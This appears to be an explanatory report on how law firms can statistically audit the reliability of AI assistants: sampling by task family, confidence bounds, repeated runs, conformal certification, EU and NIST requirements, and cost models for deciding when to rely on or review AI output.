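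*New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two tests on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One asks questions about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. Results differed more from question to question on the table test than on the argument test, but the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question again. An auditor would therefore learn more from finding out which table questions are hard than which arguments are.

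If an assistant passes nearly every task on every run, the auditor may infer that it will usually handle similar tasks that are asked in a similar way, as long as the software doesn't change. How low a failure rate the auditor can infer depends mainly on how many different tasks they tried.

Suppose instead that the AI fails the same 30 of 100 searches every time. Something about those searches is probably responsible. They may involve conflicting authorities, or the answer key may be wrong (NIST notes that estimates of each question's difficulty can help find faulty questions). But any 30 searches will have something in common by chance, so the auditor should test a suspected cause on new searches before the firm relies on that explanation.

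If about 30 searches fail on each run but the set of failed searches keeps changing, the auditor can predict how many will fail but not which ones. An inconsistent grader can produce the same pattern, so the auditor should rule that out before attributing the variation to the assistant.

A good average doesn't show how well an assistant handles a type of task that makes up little of its work. If searches are 5 percent of a firm's tasks and the assistant fails 40 percent of them but no other tasks, its overall failure rate is only 2 percent.

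### Whether high variance shows unreliability

High variance doesn't by itself show that a system is unreliable. If an assistant always answers questions about one state's law correctly and always fails when comparing states, its results vary widely between tasks, but a firm that knows this can still depend on it for single-state questions. The spread reflects a real difference in difficulty, and an assistant with no spread might be bad at both tasks.

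Total variance is even less informative for pass-or-fail results, because it depends only on the success rate. An assistant that fails every search has a variance of zero. If an update raises its success rate to 50 percent, its variance rises to the maximum, even though the assistant has improved.

Low variance can also hide repeated errors. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each of 500 general knowledge questions twenty times. Its first answer was wrong on 21.2 percent of the questions. On 15.2 percent, all twenty answers were wrong, so asking again did not produce a right answer for most of the questions it first got wrong. Taking the most frequent of the twenty answers reduced the error rate only to 20.0 percent.

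Repeating a question can make a wrong answer more likely. If an assistant names the overruled case 50 percent of the time, the controlling case 40 percent and other cases 10 percent, a lawyer who asks once has a 40 percent chance of getting the right answer, but one who asks a hundred times and takes the most frequent answer will usually get the wrong one, and it will seem strongly supported.

Variance counts against a system only if the system succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others, and inconsistent grading doesn't fully explain the difference. The auditor also needs the success rate to judge how serious the variation is.

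### Twenty searches in a sample of 400

Suppose the auditor draws 400 outputs in proportion to use. Searches are 5 percent of the work, so the sample contains 20 searches and 380 other outputs. Suppose also that the graders find no failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

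(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 380 other outputs, 0.05^(1/380) is 0.992, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8 percent. For the 20 searches, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is about 14 percent. The auditor can therefore rule out far less for search from the same perfect record, but this doesn't show that search is worse.

Pooling all 400 outputs gives an upper bound of 0.7 percent on the error rate. That is fair for the firm's work as a whole, but a partner could easily mistake it for the bound on search. An assistant that got one search in ten wrong would still have a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of getting all 20 searches in the audit right. One error in those 20 would raise the upper bound for search to about 22 percent.

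If an audit finds no failures in n searches, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. It takes 59 searches without a failure to bring the bound down to 5 percent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 percent.

### Designing the audit

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For search, a failure might be an answer that omits the controlling authority or treats an overruled case as current. If the assistant finds too little support and passes the question to a person, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success. That is sensible, but an assistant that referred every question would never fail under this definition, so the auditor should report referrals separately.

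The next step is to list the task families in use. Usage records are a better source than the vendor's brochure, because staff may have found uses that nobody planned. If earlier tests suggest a weak spot, such as questions about more than one state, those tasks should be a separate family.

The auditor then samples each family separately and at random. The table compares a sample drawn in proportion to use with one that includes more searches. The upper bounds assume that the graders find no failures.

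| Task family | Share of use | Proportional sample | Upper bound | Adjusted sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 60% | 240 | 1.2% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Explanation | 35% | 140 | 2.1% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Precedent search | 5% | 20 | 13.9% | 200 | 1.5% |

The adjusted sample costs the same and gives a much better picture of search, but the auditor can't get the overall failure rate by counting failures. Each family's rate needs a weight equal to its share of use:

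overall failure rate = sum over families of (share of use × failure rate)

Suppose the graders find 2 failures in drafting, 2 in explanation and 20 in search. That is 24 failures in 400 outputs, or 6 percent, but the weighted rate is 2.4 percent (0.60 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 10).

The auditor can also weight by harm, multiplying each term by the harm a typical failure does. If a failed search does ten times as much harm as a failure in the other families, search accounts for 72 percent of the expected harm, despite being 5 percent of the work. The factor of ten is a judgment, so the report should also give the figures without it.

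Next, the auditor repeats at least some of the tasks, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends, drawing on the study by Rabanser and colleagues. Five runs per task may be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical distribution to the success rates of all the tasks together, and its estimates from five runs per task closely tracked a reference based on 80.

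The auditor should also have someone reword a sample of the requests, preferably a lawyer who types the way busy lawyers do. A second lawyer can check that the meaning hasn't changed. The auditor then compares the results for each original request with those for its reworded version.

The graders shouldn't know which system or run produced an answer. The auditor can also include some answers with known errors to see how many the graders miss. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge answers in a single call, without a reference answer, and it approved between 38 and 94 percent of the wrong ones, depending on the test and the model that had answered. The judge in Legal Research Bench had detailed rubrics and made far fewer mistakes.

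Such misses make a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If a judge approves half of all failed searches, 20 passes in a row put an upper bound of 14 percent on the rate of failures the judge would detect, but 28 percent on the actual failure rate.

The final report should give each family's failure rate, its interval, and the number of different tasks it is based on. It should also describe the worst outputs, because a misnumbered heading and an invented precedent count equally in a failure rate. In the Princeton researchers' airline tests, a review of full transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which couldn't be seen from the accuracy scores. A larger sample might still contain a more damaging output than any found.

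### Repeated runs are not new tasks

An auditor who has only 20 searches might run each of them 19 times, which also produces 380 outputs. Even if all 380 were correct, they would not justify lowering the upper bound for search from 14 to 0.8 percent.

That would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that the outputs are independent. If the assistant's failures are stable, the other 18 runs of each search will repeat the result of the first, and the auditor still has only 20 independent observations. The 20 searches may not include, for example, a conflict between two federal appeals courts, and running them again won't add one.

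A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much the repeats are worth:

effective number of tasks = total runs / [1 + (runs per task − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 1 if a task gives the same result on every run, and 0 if every task is equally likely to fail on any run. With 380 runs spread over 20 searches, the effective sample size is 20 if r is 1, 38 if r is 0.5, and 380 if r is 0. An effective sample size of 38 would give an upper bound of roughly 8 percent. But a record without failures contains no information about r, so a cautious auditor should assume r is 1 and keep the bound at 14 percent.

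*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full guidance behind NIST's summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Nineteen runs per search give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. A firm whose lawyers will ask new questions needs to know generalized accuracy, and that estimate has a wider margin of error. In NIST's comparison of leading models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

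The guidance recommends a type of statistical model that can keep the two apart. In its simplest form, it is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = system's ability + question's easiness

Here p is the chance of success on one run. The model treats the easiness of the questions as a random sample from a wider population, so 19 runs of one question don't count as 19 questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) analyses repeated answers the same way, with a separate term for each prompt. In NIST's comparison, such models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they depend on more assumptions.

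### Certification by repeated sampling

An auditor can attach a guarantee to a system's answers where different answers are easy to tell apart. Mouzouni published a method for this in February 2026 and revised it in November. It uses only the answers, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The method starts with a calibration set of questions whose acceptable answers are known. Suppose the firm has 99 searches for which lawyers have established the controlling authority. The auditor runs each search ten times, groups the answers that name the same authority and ranks the groups by frequency. The search scores 1 if the right authority is the most frequent answer, 2 if it is the second most frequent, and so on. After the last answer in the ranking, the auditor adds a warning that the right answer may be missing. If the right authority never appears, the search's score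 is the warning's rank.

The next step, called conformal calibration, determines how far down the ranking the system has to go. The auditor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in this position:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of calibration questions and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 99 calibration questions and a miss rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If 92 questions scored 1, the threshold is 1, and the system needs to show only its most frequent answer. If 85 scored 1 and the next ten scored 2, the threshold is 2, and the system has to show its two most frequent answers.

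This works because the score of a new search from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, including its own, so it has a 90 percent chance of being in the lowest 90. The argument holds however good the assistant is, though a weak one has to show more entries.

The guarantee is that the entries shown will include either an acceptable answer or the warning at least 90 percent of the time. But the warning can be almost useless. A system that has to show two entries will include the warning even when all ten runs give the same answer, because the warning is then the second entry. This happened on three of the five tests that Mouzouni gave GPT-4.1, where 72 to 90 percent of questions carried the warning.

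A more practical figure is what Mouzouni calls the reliability level:

reliability level = calibration questions with a score of 1 / (n + 1)

The level estimates how often the most frequent answer is acceptable. In the example, it is 92 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second. Across the models and tests in the paper, it ranged from 66.5 to 96.8 percent. The estimate can be too high. On a programming test with 82 calibration problems, GPT-4.1 had a level of 69.9 percent, with a 95 percent lower bound of 61.4 percent. The level also applies only to the most frequent of ten answers, so it doesn't describe what a lawyer gets by asking once.

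An audit's result depends as much on how answers are labeled as on the mathematics. The highest level, 96.8 percent, came from a test on which GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without reference answers, so it reflects GPT-4.1's own grading standard. Drafting is harder to certify than search because someone must first decide which of ten differently worded clauses count as the same answer.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 95 percent of a firm's questions ask for explanations and the rest ask for searches. If the entries shown include the right answer for 95 percent of the explanations but for none of the searches, overall coverage is still just over 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95). The guarantee therefore holds even though every search fails without a warning.

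A reliability guarantee can stop holding when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a law firm asks an AI assistant each question several times, and the most frequent answer is right for 95 percent of explanations and 60 percent of searches. If searches make up 5 percent of the calibration set, that answer is right 93 percent of the time, which is enough for a 90 percent guarantee with one answer. If searches grow to half of the firm's questions, it is right only 78 percent of the time, although the assistant hasn't changed. Hand-picked calibration questions cause a similar problem, since they may be harder or easier than the questions lawyers ask.

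An auditor who knows the new mix can correct for it by weighting each calibration question by its family's new share of use divided by its old share. Searches would get a weight of 10 (50/5) and explanations about 0.53 (50/95). In a calibration set of 100 questions, the five searches would carry half of the total weight, so the corrected guarantee would depend heavily on five answers. The correction also assumes the new searches resemble the old ones. Certifying each family separately is safer, but it requires enough labelled questions in each. With 20 searches, the method can't guarantee more than about 95 percent (20/21), however well the assistant does.

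### What official texts ask for

The main legal requirement in the European Union is Article 15 of the AI Act, under which high-risk AI systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on July 27, postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until August 2, 2028 for systems related to products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes some uses in the administration of justice, so it may cover a research tool for judges, but it probably doesn't cover a law firm's own drafting assistant.

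Article 15 gives no minimum score, number of runs or confidence level. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The article leaves measurement methods to later work, which the European Commission is supposed to encourage. It does not expressly require separate results for each task family, so a provider might try to comply by reporting a single average that hides a weak family. The word "consistently" is also open to interpretation. A system that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent in one sense, but the separate requirement for accuracy should rule it out.

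NIST's guidance, by contrast, gives detailed methods but has no legal force. Keller and colleagues explain how to choose between the two kinds of accuracy, calculate the uncertainty of each, and separate variation between questions from variation on the same question. They don't set a passing score either. An auditor could use their methods to support the accuracy figures that Article 15 will require, but would still have to decide which families to test and how much harm each kind of failure does.

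NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a second document, a draft on the practical side of testing, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover how to choose tests, run them and report the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they have the better argument for a firm that needs to tell stable failures from erratic ones.

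### When an update makes an audit stale

An audit describes one configuration of a system. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting whatever the change affects. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the firm should retest every task family. If the vendor replaces only the database of court decisions, the firm should retest search and anything else that uses the database, but may be able to keep its results for drafting from a template.

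An audit can become outdated even if the average score stays the same. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could change which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score. Suppose an assistant passes 90 of 100 searches both before and after an update, but the ten it used to fail now pass and ten others fail. A firm that kept sending only the original ten to a lawyer would miss all the new failures.

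An erratic assistant can produce swaps like these without any update, so the auditor needs repeated runs from before the update to see how many results normally differ between two runs of the same version. A difference of 20 searches after the update is strong evidence of a change if the old runs never differed, but no sign of one if two old runs also differed on 20.

Some vendors may update a product without telling customers, so a firm should ask for notice of updates and regularly rerun the same set of tasks to detect changes. Estimating the new failure rate also requires fresh tasks, particularly if the vendor has seen the old ones and fixed those failures.

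Most high-risk systems already in use when the AI Act's requirements take effect will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A new system prompt might not count as a significant design change, yet it could change how the assistant handles every search.

An audit can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. When the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, answers that treated it as good law became wrong, even if a grader had correctly passed them the day before.

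## What the spread implies for deployment decisions

A law firm might learn from an audit that its assistant fails 2 percent of drafting tasks and 10 percent of searches. The firm then has to decide whether to use the assistant for each kind of work and how closely to check it. Those decisions depend heavily on whether its lawyers can tell which tasks the assistant will fail. Gans (2026) works out what that knowledge is worth in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

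### Gans's model of patchy knowledge

In Gans's model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest. Users see the estimates but not where those points are. The right answer follows a random path along the line, called Brownian motion, so estimates are least certain far from any of the points.

If a task lies at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is:

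error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and highest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If the safe limit for this average is 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe to walk across. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the same way, a test with one question per gap makes an AI look better than it is for someone whose tasks fall evenly along the line.

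In the full model, the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ, so its expected error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ). The payoff from using the AI is 1 − error/q, and the payoff from not using it is zero. The tolerance q is the largest error at which use still pays, and it is small when mistakes are costly. A user who can't see the gaps should therefore adopt the AI only if:

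q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Denser knowledge lowers the error but does not make it more even. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the average span under the walker to 3.4 metres, but 80 percent of the walk is still on spans four times as long as the others. If the gaps are random, the gap around a task is on average twice the mean gap, at any density.

To even out the error, a developer has to add knowledge where the gaps are widest. An extra pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would cut the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in each 2-metre span would cut it only to 6.6. The engineer's average would fall to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer who looks only at that figure has no reason to fix the widest gaps first.

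Knowing where the gaps are can justify using an AI that is too risky to rely on blindly. On the original bridge, a limit of 6 metres means q is 1, and using the AI for every task has an average payoff of −0.13. A user who could see the pylons and kept to the short spans would average +0.13, counting skipped tasks as zero. Also using the safe parts of the long spans, within about 1.2 metres of a pylon, would raise the average to 0.24. When gaps are random, a user who can't see them and is exactly at the adoption threshold gains nothing. Gans's formulas imply that a user who could see every gap would use the same AI for about 61 percent of tasks and gain 0.34 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1.

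Users have to learn from experience which tasks the AI fails at. Gans points out that if they then avoid those tasks, they may never find out that a new version can do them. A firm that has banned its assistant from some kinds of search should therefore keep testing it on those searches.

### How far the assumptions hold

The figure of 6.8 metres holds only if tasks are spread evenly along the line, which is unlikely in a law firm. Standard clauses and leading doctrines are common both in practice and in training text, so much of the firm's work may fall where knowledge is dense. If 80 percent of it fell on the short spans, the average span would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 would be too pessimistic. But lawyers may do the easy tasks themselves and give the assistant the obscure ones. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares different mixes of tasks and concludes that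 losses in use exceed those on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. A firm has to check its own records to find out whether this is true of its work.

Gans also assumes ideal interpolation, in which the AI makes the best possible estimate from what it knows. Real AI systems fall short of this because they may produce a common phrase instead of the right one, or guess because their training rewarded guessing. They can also fail at something they usually get right, whereas in Gans's model the error at a known point is always zero. Gans's model therefore describes stable weaknesses much better than erratic ones.

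Some legal answers, such as which of two precedents applies, don't lie on a scale the way notice periods do, where 45 days is halfway between 30 and 60. Gans's analysis of learning also assumes that updates never make any task worse, but real updates sometimes do.

Nobody can measure λ for a real assistant, so a firm can't apply the adoption threshold directly. It can use its audited failure rates for each task family instead. The argument that it is useful to know where an assistant fails doesn't depend on Brownian motion or a Brownian bridge.

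### Full reliance, review or no use

For each task family, the firm can rely on the assistant fully, use it with review, or not use it. The benefit of using it is the time saved compared with doing the work by hand. Against this, the firm has to set the time spent checking and the chance of an undetected error multiplied by its cost. Lawyers make mistakes too, so the expected cost of each option is:

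- **No use:** time by hand + lawyer's error rate × cost of an error
- **Full reliance:** time to instruct the assistant + its error rate × cost of an error
- **Use with review:** time to instruct + time to check + rate of errors found × time to repair one + rate of errors missed × cost of an error

The numbers below are hypothetical. They express everything in minutes of work and assume that repaired work is correct.

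| | Drafting a routine clause | Precedent search |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 60 | 240 |
| Time to instruct the assistant | 5 | 10 |
| Lawyer's error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Assistant's error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Time to repair an error | 20 | 240 |
| Cost of an undetected error | 600 | 3,000 |
| Quick check | 15, finds 80% of errors | 20, finds 25% of errors |
| Thorough check | 45, finds 95% of errors | 120, finds 75% of errors |

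If the firm checks each search quickly, for example, it finds errors in 5 percent of searches and misses errors in 15 percent. The expected time is 10 + 20 + 0.05 × 240 + 0.15 × 3,000, or 492 minutes.

| Expected cost in minutes | Drafting | Precedent search |
|---|---|---|
| No use | 72 | 390 |
| Full reliance | 35 | 610 |
| Quick check | 27 | 492 |
| Thorough check | 52 | 316 |

The clause needs only a quick check. If an undetected error in it would lose the firm less than about 395 minutes, the firm should rely on the assistant without checking. For search, using the assistant with a thorough check is better than searching by hand, but using it with a quick check is worse. If the thorough check took more than 194 minutes, the firm should do the searches by hand.

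The firm can save time, even without a better assistant, if it knows which searches the assistant is likely to fail. Suppose a quarter of the searches compare several states' laws, and the assistant fails 56 percent of those but only 8 percent of the rest, so its overall failure rate is still 20 percent. If the other numbers are unchanged, the firm should do the multi-state searches by hand and check the others thoroughly. The average time then falls from 316 to 251 minutes.

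The cost of an error is the hardest number to estimate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests calculating the cost at which the decision would change:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra undetected errors per task

With a quick check, the assistant saves 198 minutes per search but lets through 10 more errors per hundred searches than a lawyer would make. It is therefore worth using only if an error loses the firm less than 1,980 minutes, or 33 hours. If the partners agree that a missed precedent loses more than that, they can decide against a quick check without knowing whether the loss is 50 hours or 80.

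Lijo also models how long a reviewer should check. Suppose an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking then saves time only if the assistant's error rate is above 0.85 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this threshold, the firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Above that rate, a better assistant saves time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors. A reviewer who knows that 10 percent of drafts contain an error should check each one for about 12 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. The two rates match exactly only under a simple assumption about how people find errors, but reviewers may well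 check less carefully as an assistant improves.

Trusting the assistant too much is worse than trusting it too little. In the same example with a 10 percent error rate, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

The lawyer who decides how much to check may not bear all the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an undetected search error loses the firm and its client 3,000 minutes but loses the lawyer only 300. The lawyer's expected loss is then 70 minutes with full reliance on the AI, 181 with a thorough check and 255 with working by hand. The lawyer's best choice is therefore the worst one for the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that workers can delegate too much for this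 reason even if they are rational and judge the AI accurately. In the paper's model, a small difference in checking skill can also change a worker's best choice from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. A firm therefore shouldn't let each lawyer decide how much to check risky work.

### Whether reviewers catch fluent errors

These calculations depend heavily on how many errors a reviewer finds, and there is little evidence on that. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Those reviewers were judging research papers, not checking AI drafts, so their success rate may not apply to lawyers. But the result suggests that expert readers can miss a serious error when nothing draws their attention to it.

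Readers of AI output are also prone to automation bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two forms: accepting something false that the AI wrote, and failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. Many of the consultants in the 2023 trial made the first mistake. The second may be more dangerous in a precedent search, because when the AI omits a case, there is no suspicious sentence for the reader to notice.

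Omissions are hard for AI reviewers too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. All the reviewers together found 93, so adding a second one can help a lot. Litvak had created each of the seven errors they all missed by deleting information. The study didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how much time a lawyer would waste on them.

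How much reviewers check also depends on how accurate they believe the drafter is. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true error rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. This doesn't show how people would behave, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A link to the exact paragraph of a court judgment may therefore help reviewers more than a general warning to check everything.

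A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts. These should include omissions and overruled cases as well as invented cases, and the firm should correct any that the reviewers miss before the drafts go out.

Review can also use up most of the time that AI saves. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the paper on the test reported that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed. Less of the work from newer models has to be redone, but someone still has to review it.

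### Remedies and their limits

National Law Review makes the common suggestion to split a task into smaller ones, because models gave more consistent answers on simpler tasks. Splitting alone may not help much, since errors still compound over the same number of steps. Splitting helps mainly because a person can check each result before the next step builds on it. In the earlier ten-step search, checks that caught and fixed 80 percent of errors would raise the success rate from 60 to about 90 percent. But this takes ten checks instead of one, and a model that sees only part of a contract may miss a conflict with another clause.

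Running a task twice and comparing the answers works well for catching erratic errors but not stable ones. Suppose an assistant has a 20 percent chance of getting any search wrong on each run, and makes a different mistake each time. Two runs will agree on 64 percent of searches, always on the right answer, and a lawyer has to check only the other 36 percent.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) found both kinds of error when it tested four models three times each on document work from financial services. When the models screened names against a reference list, their results were identical on every repeat but only about 98 percent accurate, so repeated runs wouldn't have caught any of the errors. When the models compared several documents, their repeated answers matched exactly for only 53 percent of items. Repeated runs would have exposed this instability, but someone would then have had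 to check nearly half of the items.

Comparing different models can catch errors that one model makes every time, provided the others don't share them. It can also create a lot of work. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models failed to agree on 63 percent of 1,000 real claims. A firm that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would save little time if its models disagreed that often.

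Source checks can catch invented citations, because a program can look up each case. They are much less effective when a case is real but doesn't support the point. The research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested retrieved real documents and still produced false or unsupported statements. Citations also don't necessarily make answers more accurate. When Ahuja required the models to cite their sources, state their confidence and decline when a document didn't support an answer, accuracy was 94.8 percent, compared with 96.2 percent without these requirements.

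Those requirements did make the output easier to check. The plain version didn't indicate which items to check, so reviewers would have had to check them all. With stated confidence, they could start with the items with the lowest confidence and needed to check only 49 percent. The target was to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of items, and 17 of 20 combinations of model and task met it. Having the models check their own work reduced the share reviewers needed to check to 44 percent, but only 16 combinations met the target, and the process took more than twice as long as the plain version.

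An assistant can also abstain when its confidence is low, but this works only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, and for summaries in Ahuja's tests it averaged 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Withholding the less confident half of such summaries would remove about half of the errors and about half of the good work. A firm should measure discrimination for each task family before it lets reviewers skip any outputs.

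Routing means sending a task to another tool or a person. It suits stable weaknesses that the firm can recognise in advance, such as poor performance on multi-state searches. The router can also make mistakes, for example by treating a question as purely one of Virginia law when the contract specifies New York law. Another model may fail at the same task, and a person's time is limited.

A firm can also route hard tasks to a slower mode that reasons more. Gans treats the extra reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer. In the middle of an 8-metre span, the first estimate has an error of 2, and combining it with an independent estimate whose error is 1 lowers the error to 0.67. If q is 1 and the extra reasoning costs 0.2, the payoff rises from −1 to 0.13. In the middle of a 2-metre span, the same reasoning would lower the payoff from 0.5 to 0.47. Extra reasoning is therefore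 worth using only for the harder task, so the firm needs to know which task is harder.

### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomously an AI system works, the more reliable it should have to be. An inconsistent suggestion is annoying but does no damage if a lawyer approves each draft, but if an agent sends the document itself, nobody is there to stop a bad one. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

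The principle is sound, but it depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If an assistant fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 80 of the failures, 20 get through. An autonomous agent would need a 98 percent success rate to do as well. If the reviewer catches only 20, then 80 get through, and an autonomous agent would need just 92 percent. So when review is careless, a firm shouldn't lower its standard much just because a person nominally approves the work.

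The required reliability also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. An agent that saves drafts in a folder could reasonably run unattended with an error rate that would be too high if the agent filed them in court. A firm can also let an agent work alone on only part of a job, such as collecting cases, and require a lawyer to approve anything that leaves the office.

How much supervision an agent needs also depends on its pattern of failure. If its failures are stable and recognisable, the firm can block it from those tasks and let it do the rest alone, but it would have to supervise an erratic agent on everything. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they become more capable. A perfect model would be perfectly reliable, but current models aren't perfect, and two with the same accuracy can need very different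 amounts of supervision.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent might behave safely 99 percent of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. A firm can likewise prohibit certain actions, such as disclosing a client's privileged documents, however much time the agent saves.

### Human workers are inconsistent too

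A defender of AI could object that this holds AI to a standard people don't meet. A study of American federal judges in 1986–87, cited in the National Law Review, found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. If courts tolerate such differences, it seems odd to reject an AI assistant because its memos vary.

According to the article, human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns linked to physical and psychological factors, while AI inconsistency is random noise with no visible trigger. Lawyers who use AI therefore have a new kind of inconsistency to manage in addition to the human kind.

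That difference doesn't always favor people. If a judge is consistently harsh toward some defendants, asking the same judge again won't help, but a firm can reduce an assistant's random variation by running it several times. Some AI errors are also consistent, as with the assistant that always cites *Casey*. But random variation is harder to anticipate. A supervisor can learn that one associate is careless with dates and check them, but can't predict which run of an assistant will go wrong.

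The sentencing figure compares different judges, whereas the AI experiments gave the same question to the same model many times. A fair comparison would require asking the same lawyers the same research questions again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers.

The objection is right that a firm is choosing between the assistant and a fallible lawyer, so the comparison includes the lawyer's own error rate. If lawyers missed the controlling case in 15 percent of searches instead of 5 percent, the total for working by hand would be 690 minutes instead of 390, and even full reliance on the assistant, at 610 minutes, would use less time.

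Equal error rates can carry different risks. If twenty lawyers each get 5 percent of searches wrong, their mistakes will probably be scattered across different points of law. If they all use an assistant with the same error rate that consistently gets the same points wrong, every client who asks about one of those points may get the same wrong advice, and a colleague who checks with the same assistant will get it too.
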